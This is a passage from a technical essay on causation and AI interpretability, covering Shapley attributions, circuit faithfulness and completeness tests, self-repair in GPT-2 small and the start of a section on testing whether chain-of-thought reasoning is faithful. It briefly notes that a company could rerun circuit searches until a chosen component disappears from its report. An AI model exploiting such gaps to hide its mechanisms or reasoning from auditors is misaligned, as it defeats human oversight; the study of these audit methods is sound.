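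The theorem settles which attributions to use only if we accept its conditions, and local accuracy is a questionable condition for a test of causation. The individual effects of the two features add up to 0 under OR and 2 under AND, while the output is 1 in both cases, so local accuracy rules out the but-for answer for both models. Courts do not expect causes to add up in this way, and the court in *Kingston* treated each fire as a cause of the whole loss.

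When several defendants split damages, their shares must add up to the total. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to the third Restatement's procedure for apportioning damages, first by causation and then by responsibility. This is a natural legal use for Shapley values, but it comes after a court has decided who caused the harm.

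Anyone who divides credit among features must first choose which model output to divide. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the most important feature, and even the sign of a feature's Shapley value, can depend on whether one explains a model's probability, its log-odds or its final decision. The choice of output also matters for the lender that denies anyone with 10 or more risk points. The applicant has 9 points for missed payments, 9 for high debt and 1 for a change of address. With a baseline of no points, the Shapley values for the total are 9, 9 and 1. For the denial, they are 1/3 each, because any two of the items are enough to reach 10 points and no single item is.

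Shanklin and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, and DeYoung and colleagues were similarly cautious in declining to "privilege any one metric". Still, some scores suit a particular purpose better than others. If a lender tells an applicant that a higher credit score would have led to approval, the but-for test is the right one to apply. Under that test, the claim is false for the applicant with both a flag and a low score.

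But Shanklin and colleagues find agreement among the eight criteria partly because of their own rules. To fit the functional, a criterion may use no information about the model except its scores for the original and altered inputs. They mention that an explanation might instead be called faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, and treat this as a rival idea of accuracy. That rival idea separates the flag from the low score in CASCADE. No choice of comparisons, assessment and aggregation can separate them there without also separating them in PARALLEL, because the two models give the same score for every input. Specifying the requirement more fully can settle whether an audit should test for dependence or sufficiency, but it cannot make the functional detect preemption.

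### Reproducing a failure or avoiding it

An auditor can report necessity and sufficiency separately. Watson and colleagues find minimal sufficient sets of features and report how much of the outcome they cover. Suppose that all four combinations of two features are equally common. Under OR, every input with the first feature produces a 1, and two-thirds of the inputs that produce a 1 have that feature. Under AND, half of the inputs with the first feature produce a 1, and all of the inputs that produce a 1 have it. These pairs of numbers distinguish the two models, while Shapley values do not. However, "necessity" here means the share of inputs producing a 1 that have the feature, so under OR it is two-thirds even for an input with both features, where removing the first would change nothing.

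Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, use sufficient and necessary explanations for different purposes. They study simulated self-driving cars that crash on tracks with obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, which helps engineers create more crashes to study. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the original track prevents that crash, which helps engineers avoid it. The distinction is older than this study, since *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work that looked for the smallest region sufficient for a prediction and the smallest region whose removal destroys it.

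In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it. An engineer who knew only the first set could reproduce the crash but might try to prevent it by removing only obstacle 3.

Checking every set of obstacles is slow, so Yaacov and colleagues first remove obstacles at random to estimate each one's degree of responsibility, then start the search with those that have the highest estimates. On one short, narrow track with 15 obstacles, this took 161 simulation runs, compared with 442 for an exhaustive search. In a more challenging simulator the savings were often smaller, such as 324 runs instead of 340 on a curved track with 19 obstacles. With 400 runs available for repairing a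 track, moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation produced safe tracks that were closer to the original than those of two other methods in almost every setting.

These definitions also distinguish the OR model from the AND model. Under OR, each feature alone is a sufficient explanation, and the only necessary explanation is the pair. Under AND, each feature alone is a necessary explanation, and the only sufficient explanation is the pair. This supports the view that the right score depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to reproduce an output and someone who wants to prevent it need different sets of features.

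For the applicant to CASCADE, the sets are the same as under OR, and they are useful as advice. Either a flag or a low score is enough to reproduce the denial, so the applicant has to clear the flag and raise the score to avoid another one. But an applicant who asks why the lender denied this application wants to know which fact the lender acted on. Yaacov and colleagues treat the car's controller as a black box and connect the obstacles directly to the outcome, so their causal model has no variable like R, the failed credit check in CASCADE, that could record which obstacle the controller acted on.

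## What do circuit scores miss when components are redundant?

A circuit specifies components inside the network, so unlike a rationale it could show whether a step such as CASCADE's credit check ran. But researchers also judge circuits by removing parts of the network and measuring what changes. When two components do the same job, removing one may change little because the other still does it, so the test can miss both.

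### Faithfulness, completeness and sparsity

To score a circuit C, a researcher ablates every component outside it and measures how well the network still does the task. Wang and colleagues measured this performance, F, by how strongly GPT-2 small favored the correct name over the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Writing M for the whole network, they defined

- faithfulness = |F(M) − F(C)|

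Lower is better. F was 3.56 for the whole network, and their circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the full performance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in the benchmark *MIB*, use a ratio:

- faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

Here ∅ is the network with every component ablated, and a perfect circuit scores 1.

Both formulas average over a dataset, so a circuit can score well and still misdescribe how the model reached a particular output. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of a task, such as active and passive sentences, and found that circuits from one variant often failed on another. The scores also depend on how the researcher ablates the components outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes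 in method often altered the scores significantly.

Sparsity, 1 − |C|/|M|, is the share of the network's edges (connections between components) that the circuit leaves out. Without a sparsity measure, the whole network would count as the best circuit because it is perfectly faithful, even though it explains nothing.

Circuit faithfulness is the sufficiency score from the previous section, applied to components instead of input features. It has the same blind spot. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and combines their results with OR. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet the model uses both. They therefore added a knockout test of completeness, which removes the same set K from the circuit and from the whole network and compares what remains:

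- incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, which should be small for every set K within C

If the circuit C consists only of C₁, and the removed set K is all of C₁, then the circuit has nothing left while the network still has C₂, so the test shows that C omitted C₂.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole classes of heads with the same function, and their circuit looked complete. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. They also built a simpler circuit without some of the heads. It was at least as faithful, within 0.1 of the full model, but it failed the completeness test even on random sets.

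Other researchers prefer a removal test, which ablates the whole circuit and measures what the rest of the network can do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the formula

- completeness = [F(M∖C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

A perfect circuit scores 0 because nothing outside it can do the task. This is the but-for test applied to the circuit as a whole. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) adopt a version of this test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, citing the worry that trying too few sets K makes the knockout test unreliable.

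The knockout test includes the other two as special cases. When K is empty, it compares C with M, which is faithfulness. When K is all of C, it compares the empty circuit with M∖C, which is the removal test. A circuit can pass in both cases but fail when K contains only some of C. In *Kingston*, the house burned because it was flammable and at least one of two fires reached it. Suppose a "circuit" for the loss contains the railway's fire and the flammable house, but not the northwest fire.

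| Removed (K) | Circuit alone | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (faithfulness) | Burns | Burns |
| Railway's fire | Survives | Burns |
| Flammability | Survives | Survives |
| Both (removal test) | Survives | Survives |

The circuit gets perfect scores for faithfulness and removal, although it omits one of two duplicative causes. A test reveals the omission only if it removes the railway's fire but leaves the house flammable. An auditor who relied on the first two scores, which are easier to compute, would miss every duplicate that shares a necessary component with the circuit.

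Wang and colleagues also check for unnecessary components. A component v passes their minimality test if removing it makes a large difference once some other set K has been removed, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for at least one K. If F can only be 0 or 1, and removing components never raises F, this is the NESS test applied to components, though the paper does not mention the law. Sufficiency is determined by ablation, and v must be a necessary element of the sufficient set C∖K. Every head in their circuit made a difference of at least 1% of the original performance for some K. The minimality test can therefore confirm that the components in a circuit are causes, but checking for causes the circuit leaves out requires the completeness test.

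### Mueller's two problems

Most circuit searches remove one component at a time. Mueller argues that they therefore have low recall, meaning they find only some of the real causes. Suppose two neurons each push a third neuron close to its maximum, and together they push it only slightly further. Removing either one barely changes the third neuron, so a search misses both. Mueller expects this to be common because networks are so redundant. Engineers can often delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to copy it, with little loss of performance.

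The other problem is that dependence is not always transitive. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so it would be strange to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. The condition Beckers added to the step-by-step NESS test excludes such causes.

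In a circuit, an edge from A to B and another from B to the output do not establish that the output depends on A. But a search that keeps only components that measurably affect the output can miss how the model built its intermediate steps. In the small model Pythia 70M, earlier researchers had identified a component that continues numbered lists but had found nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain of components that detected individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, responded to Mueller's concerns by looking for whole paths through a network instead of separate edges.

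Mueller argues that missing even a few causes among many matters, because the losses are not random. A model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search would then systematically miss those kinds. Mueller also argues that the puzzles about causation apply to neural networks, even though the puzzles assume that things either happen or don't, while a network's activations vary continuously. A redundant component's measured effect can still be close to zero, and researchers usually turn continuous effects into a yes or no anyway, by keeping only components whose effects exceed a threshold.

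The reply to the second objection depends on how often the measured effect is close to zero. Mueller concedes that simultaneous overdetermination, which lawyers would call duplicative causation, "has not yet been attested in large language models". When several components push toward the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one makes a visible difference. As of 2024, therefore, the argument showed that searches would miss duplicates if a large model had them, but not that any large model did.

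The later *MIB* benchmark offers some indirect evidence. Measuring each edge's effect exactly should give better circuits than estimating it. On the name task, the exact method did slightly better than the estimates in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49 on a measure where 0 is best, while the leading estimates scored 0.01 and 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing several edges at once. But they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples, and the estimates also consider edges one at a time, so redundancy may not explain the gap.

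### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues explain more precisely which components a search loses. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. The AND and OR gates work like the AND and OR models in the previous section, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

They then compare two ways of testing an input. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one activation to its normal value. If a gate has two inputs, each equal to 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, its value is as follows.

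| Inputs | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One normal, one corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising moves from the top row to the middle one. This changes the outputs of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate, so noising finds the inputs to AND and misses those to OR. Denoising moves from the bottom row to the middle one, which changes the outputs of OR and ADDER but not AND.

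In legal terms, noising is the but-for test. Denoising resembles section 27 of the third Restatement, under which a court sets the other fire aside before applying that test. Like section 27, denoising has difficulty with preemption, since it would count even the preempted low score in CASCADE as a cause.

Most searches use noising and also reward small circuits. Once a circuit contains one input to an OR gate, adding another makes it larger but cannot make it more faithful. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit therefore keeps every edge into AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. By the same reasoning, the smallest circuit that passes the removal test keeps every edge into OR and ADDER gates but only one edge into each AND gate, since breaking one edge is enough to disable the gate. For these results, Chen and colleagues assume that each gate feeds directly into the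 output. That assumption matters in the flammable house example, where an AND gate follows the OR gate and a circuit can pass the removal test with only one of the two fires.

The search method determines which OR edges, if any, survive. ACDC, a greedy method, tests edges one at a time and permanently drops those that make little difference. It drops the first OR edge it tests and keeps the other, which has become necessary. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradually adjusting random starting values, so those values determine which OR edge it keeps. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all the others still in place, so it drops both OR edges. Chen and colleagues confirmed this behavior in a one-layer model they built to contain each kind of gate.

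A sparse, faithful circuit resembles a verdict that names only one of the two fires in *Kingston*. A judge using ACDC's procedure would first ask whether the house would have burned without the railway's fire, find that it would, and exclude that fire from consideration. With only the northwest fire left, the judge would find it necessary and blame it for the whole loss. If the judge had taken the fires in the other order, he or she would have blamed the railway's fire instead. Using EAP is like applying the but-for test to each fire separately and finding that neither caused the loss.

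The verdict that names only one fire is true, since that fire was a cause, but it misleads anyone who takes it as the full account. Reporting a single circuit would also be easy to abuse, because a company that did not want to disclose a component could rerun the search with new random seeds until it found a faithful circuit without that component.

### Testing the gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by using noising and denoising together. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

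For the name task, the researchers removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. For AND gates, removing one edge had about as much effect as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had much more effect than removing one. These results fit the theory, but the OR result was to be expected, since the method had labeled edges as OR partly because noising one of them had little effect. The AND result is better evidence because the labels did not depend on removing two edges at once.

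They next ran each search with 30 random seeds to check how much chance affects the result. They counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed (the Hamming distance). For the name task, the table gives the average distance with noising alone minus the average with both methods.

| Search | 100-edge circuits | 1,000-edge circuits | 5,000-edge circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3.4 | 21.8 | 127 |
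| EAP | 0.6 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 8.4 | 89.6 | 509.5 |

Every number is positive, so circuits varied less from run to run when the search used both methods. The other two tasks gave similar results. Two circuits of 5,000 edges can differ on at most 10,000 edges, so the reduction is about 5% of the maximum for Edge Pruning and about 1% for ACDC. EAP's small numbers do not make it more trustworthy, because a method that always omits both OR edges is also consistent, as is a judge who always rules that neither fire caused the damage.

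Removing a circuit found with both methods also damaged the model's performance more than removing one with the same number of edges found by noising alone. One would expect this if the first circuit contained more of the duplicates.

However, the fuller circuits were no more faithful overall. They beat circuits found by noising alone for EAP, but the two kinds were similar for ACDC and Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior. But their theory predicts this result, since adding a second OR edge cannot raise faithfulness. The second edge would still matter to an engineer trying to disable a behavior, who has to cut both edges.

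Benchmarks can reinforce the preference for incomplete circuits. *MIB* measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, and combines the results into two scores. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other rewards circuits that match the full model's performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used both. Neither score includes a removal or knockout test. At small sizes, using an edge for a duplicate component leaves one fewer for components that would raise the score.

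Different kinds of gate also seem to serve different functions. In the name task, OR gates mostly received edges from heads that did the same job, while AND gates combined heads with different jobs. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which supports Mueller's view that effects in language models are usually additive.

### More than one circuit for the same behavior

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways on average. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. They note that larger models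 might behave differently, and that several explanations may not be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control the model. They are a problem in an audit, because an explanation of how the model reached an output should not depend on which of the 85 circuits someone happened to find.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by finding one circuit, then penalizing the search for reusing its edges. On the name task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96, though each was 100% accurate by itself. Across 20 runs, 11 of the 7,382 edges used appeared in every circuit. They also showed that ACDC's results can be arbitrary. When they changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer, 174 of the 608 edges it found appeared in every circuit.

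They conclude that many nearly separate mechanisms support the same task, but the small overlap makes the circuits look more separate than they are. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. If the two were independent, the second should still have worked. The most likely explanation is that both need some of the shared edges, just as both fires needed a flammable house. Consistent with this, a core of 11 edges common to several circuits was over 90% accurate by itself, and three of those edges were 86.7% accurate.

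Those three edges provide better evidence of redundancy, because the researchers also removed them from the full model and left everything else running. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. The three polluting factories follow the same pattern, since any two releases are enough to kill the fish. Each edge therefore fails the but-for test but counts as a cause under NESS. However, the edges lie along a single path through the network. If accuracy depended only on that path, removing one edge should do as much harm as removing two, so other parts of the network must be involved.

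Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in three newer models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question had the answer "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, copying just four of them was enough. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where copying all 12 neurons changed Qwen's answer, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

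This is closer to the opposite of duplicative causation, because if changing either group alters the answer, the original answer depended on both, and each passes the but-for test. The neurons' effects were largely additive, like votes. Separate groups could change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where that answer had a narrow lead, compared with 4 of 13 where its lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between narrow and larger leads after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is only suggestive.

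There is also evidence against duplicates. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for distinguishing living from nonliving things, then ran the same search on what was left. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing that could do the task. This makes a separate, compact duplicate unlikely, but the search would have missed a duplicate that needed part of the removed circuit.

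Engineers may be able to reduce redundancy by training the model further. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to do this that concentrates a behavior in fewer edges. In circuits of eight edges or fewer, removing any edge lowered accuracy by at least five percentage points. In the largest circuit for one task, removing a single edge never lowered accuracy that much. Ordinary ablation works well on the small circuits, but the training changes the model, so the results may not explain how the original model reached its outputs.

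The evidence for duplicative causation is therefore stronger than when Mueller wrote, but still incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time. Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. But a circuit's success in isolation shows only that it is sufficient, and the poison in the shooting case was sufficient too. Even the result for the three edges could arise if the rest of the network reacted to each removal. A researcher has to measure what a component does before and after the ablation to find out whether it was already contributing or started only afterward.

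## Is self-repair in language models a form of preemption?

Wang and colleagues removed the three attention heads that copy the correct name into GPT-2 small's answer, and were surprised that the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads whose influence on the answer had grown, and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers.

Researchers call this self-repair, because downstream components offset part of the effect of an ablation. It resembles the case of the poisoned man who is shot. If the name movers produce the answer and the backups would have produced it otherwise, then the name movers preempt the backups, and an ablation misses the real cause just as the but-for test misses the shooter. But research from 2026 casts doubt on whether the backups were inactive before the ablation.

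### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

McGrath et al. (2023) gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's top answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that some late feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately,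 reduced support for the top answer. These layers reduced it less after the researchers ablated an attention layer that favored that answer. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer.

Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while several families of models processed ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

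### Direct and total effect

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when the rest of the network can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If they remove the head and the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the difference:

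- self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

An auditor who looked only at the total effect would credit the head with less than half of what it added.

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation. They suggested that theories of actual causation might help but did not pursue the idea, which fits their definitions well. Measuring a direct effect applies the test from Halpern's modified definition with every other component held fixed. This misses any effect a head has through later components, so freezing only the suspected backups is often better.

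*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small. On the paper's prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the model's margin in favor of the correct name from 2.57 to 2.29. Also freezing the eight backups at their original outputs reduced the margin by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore accounted for part of the repair, and removing the name movers alone had understated their effect.

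### Were the backups idle?

For this to be preemption, the backups must also have been inactive before the ablation, as the credit check is in CASCADE when the applicant has a fraud flag. The evidence suggests that they were only partly inactive. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups directly contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the ablation, so about a third of their eventual contribution was already present. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that four of the eight closely resembled name movers before ablation. As a group, the backups look like a mixture of a duplicative cause, which was already contributing, and a preempted one, which could have contributed more, though some individual heads may have been idle before the ablation.

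Some self-repair involves no backup. Before a language model scores possible next words, it divides its combined internal signal by a measure of that signal's size. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so everything else is divided by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warned against treating the figure as precise. Because setting a head to zero can change the scale especially sharply, they recommend avoiding that baseline or freezing the scaling factor. In GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues froze the scaling, so rescaling is not the main reason for the increase.

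### Every ablation is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were already suppressing the answer in the intact model, and an ablation merely reduces that suppression.

Rushing and Nanda described a small version of this. Suppose one component adds 1 to a word's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference looks like repair, even though no other component has started to raise the score.

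An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot show whether a component switched on or had been responding in proportion all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a near-copy that had the opposite answer. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then set the core's activation to a value v and defined the dose as

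- λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the original and paired statements, and Δ is its activation on the paired statement minus its activation on the original. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation no longer indicates which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has its activation from the paired statement.

Every ablation of the core gives a dose on this scale, but the researcher usually doesn't choose the dose. Replacing the activation with its average gives a dose of about 0 for a typical pair, but for some pairs the dose reached 5.1 in absolute value. Replacing it with the activation from a random prompt gives a dose near 1 if that prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite one. These differences in dose might explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

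At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component supported the correct answer. They summarize the results with an affine law, meaning a straight line:

- E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly the contribution changes with the core's signal. They call a component a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning that its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 neurons and similar units they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

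In GPT-2 small, they varied two of the name movers and tested the ten later-layer heads that belong to the published circuit or are closely associated with it. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head that Wang and colleagues had found to lower the correct name's score in the intact model. The next steepest was −0.13.

### Neither a backup nor a duplicate

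If an apparent backup component was actually counteracting the main one, it is neither a preempted cause nor a duplicative one. Suppose a heater warms a room while an air conditioner runs against it. When someone turns off the heater, the room cools less than expected because the air conditioner also slows down. The air conditioner was neither helping to heat the room nor ready to heat it if the heater stopped. Neither the merged fires nor the poisoned man involves a cause that counteracts the harm.

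The distinction also affects what an auditor can learn from an ablation. In the example with 1 and −0.7, the first component made a net difference of 0.3, because it also caused the opposing −0.7. The ablation measures this net difference correctly, although it doesn't show the two larger effects that produce it. With an idle backup, the compensation happens only after the ablation, so an auditor can infer little from a small total effect about what the original component did.

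But a straight line with a negative slope does not prove that a component was opposing the answer. CASCADE becomes gradual if the flag F varies between 0 and 1 and R = S × (1 − F). For an applicant with a low score, R then rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the flag weakens, yet the low score is still a preempted cause when F = 1. Telling whether a component was idle requires both its slope and its contribution in the intact model, which is own + γ.

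Three of the fits that Ahmad and colleagues report show why this matters. All three components meet their definition of a counterweight. The last two columns are averages over true and false statements, calculated from the fitted lines.

| Component | own | γ | Intact model (λ = 1) | Core's signal removed (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in Qwen2.5-7B | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 |
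| Neuron in Mistral-7B | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Part of an attention head in Mistral-7B | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 |

The Qwen neuron pushes against the right answer in both states, but less strongly once the core's signal is gone, which fits the counterweight account well. The Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing until the signal is gone and then begins to help, as an idle backup would, although the average could hide different behavior on true and false statements. The part of the attention head already helps while the signal is present and helps more once it is gone.

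By the same calculation, about 40 of the 52 counterweights were opposing the right answer in the intact models. The account is therefore right about most, but not all, of the components with negative slopes. In GPT-2 small, one of the seven heads with negative slopes is the third name mover, which Wang and colleagues had found to be among the heads that most strongly supported the correct name, so it was not opposing the answer in any ordinary sense. Gong and colleagues reported that the eight backups also gave positive support as a group before any ablation, but they measured only direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects.

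### How far does the dose account reach?

The main experiments cover one task, with the answer read from a single word. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights were associated with words such as "true" or "fake", so 52 out of 81 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in language models. The GPT-2 test is a useful check because other researchers chose the task and identified the heads, but it covers only ten heads in a small model.

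The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which the responses level off. The count of 68 comes from testing whether each slope was zero, which doesn't establish that the response was straight. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A gentle curve predicted them better, so the response is smooth but not exactly linear. This is still good evidence against a sudden switch in most of the components tested.

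Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that have almost no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They conjecture that counterweights also explain why models partly recover after researchers suppress their tendency to refuse requests, but have not tested this. The evidence suggests that counterweights are a common source of apparent self-repair on these tasks, but not necessarily the only one.

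### Telling the three structures apart

An auditor can distinguish duplicates, backups and counterweights by combining several interventions. In three invented networks, components A and B contribute to a score, and the network answers "Mary" if the score is at least 2. A contributes 4 in each network. In the first, B is a duplicate and always contributes 3. In the second, B is a backup that contributes 0 but switches to 3 if A is removed. In the third, B is a counterweight that contributes −3 but returns to 0 if A is removed, and the rest of the network contributes 3.

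| Score | Duplicates | Idle backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Remove A, freeze B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing A leaves a score of 3 and the answer "Mary" in every network, so an auditor who checked only whether the answer changed would dismiss A each time. The auditor can identify the duplicates by also freezing B at its original contribution, because the score then stays at 3 only in their network. In the other two networks it falls to 0, so A is an actual cause by itself under Halpern's modified definition.

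However, freezing cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because it blocks the response of both. The further loss of 0.57 in GPT-2 small shows that the backups' response mattered, but not whether they had been idle, helping or opposing. Removing both components does distinguish them. The score falls to 0 if B was a backup, but stays at 3 if B was a counterweight, because B would not have helped.

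Gong and colleagues report that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In the invented networks, removing both A and B does 3 more damage than the sum of the separate removals, whether B is a backup or a counterweight. The excess therefore shows that B responds to A's removal, but not whether B was idle or opposing. To distinguish these two cases, the auditor should compare removing both with removing A alone.

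Graded interventions also show how the response develops. If B stays level and then jumps, it has a threshold. If it changes steadily, its contribution at full strength shows whether it began by helping, opposing or doing nothing. Real components can fall between these types, so an auditor should report each component's contribution before and after the intervention instead of assigning it to one type.

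The auditor also has to find B. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if the auditor examines each component separately in the intact model. Their method measures the effect of ablating each candidate before and after removing a chosen set of components, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just detecting components that react to any disturbance. But the auditor must already know which components to remove.

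All these interventions can put a network into states that no real input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that its behavior in those states may be misleading. Self-repair also varies so much from word to word that the auditor needs to run the tests on the output in dispute.

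## How do several sufficient reasons distort tests of written reasoning?

A language model that writes out its reasoning has at least two sources for its answer, the question and the text it has just written, and either may be enough on its own. If the prompt includes a hint that gives the answer, the model may also be able to work out that answer without the hint. Tests of written reasoning usually change only one of these sources, so they have the same problem as ablations of single features or components.

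Researchers mainly use two kinds of test. In a hint test, they add a cue to the question, such as a professor's opinion. If the answer follows the cue, they check whether the reasoning cites it as a reason, to find causes that the text leaves out. In a step test, they delete or corrupt part of the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, to test whether the text was itself a cause.

### Hint tests count only changed answers

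*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a version of the test in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then add a hint that points to a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, another model judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If not, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. If the model does not switch, the researchers do not score the case.

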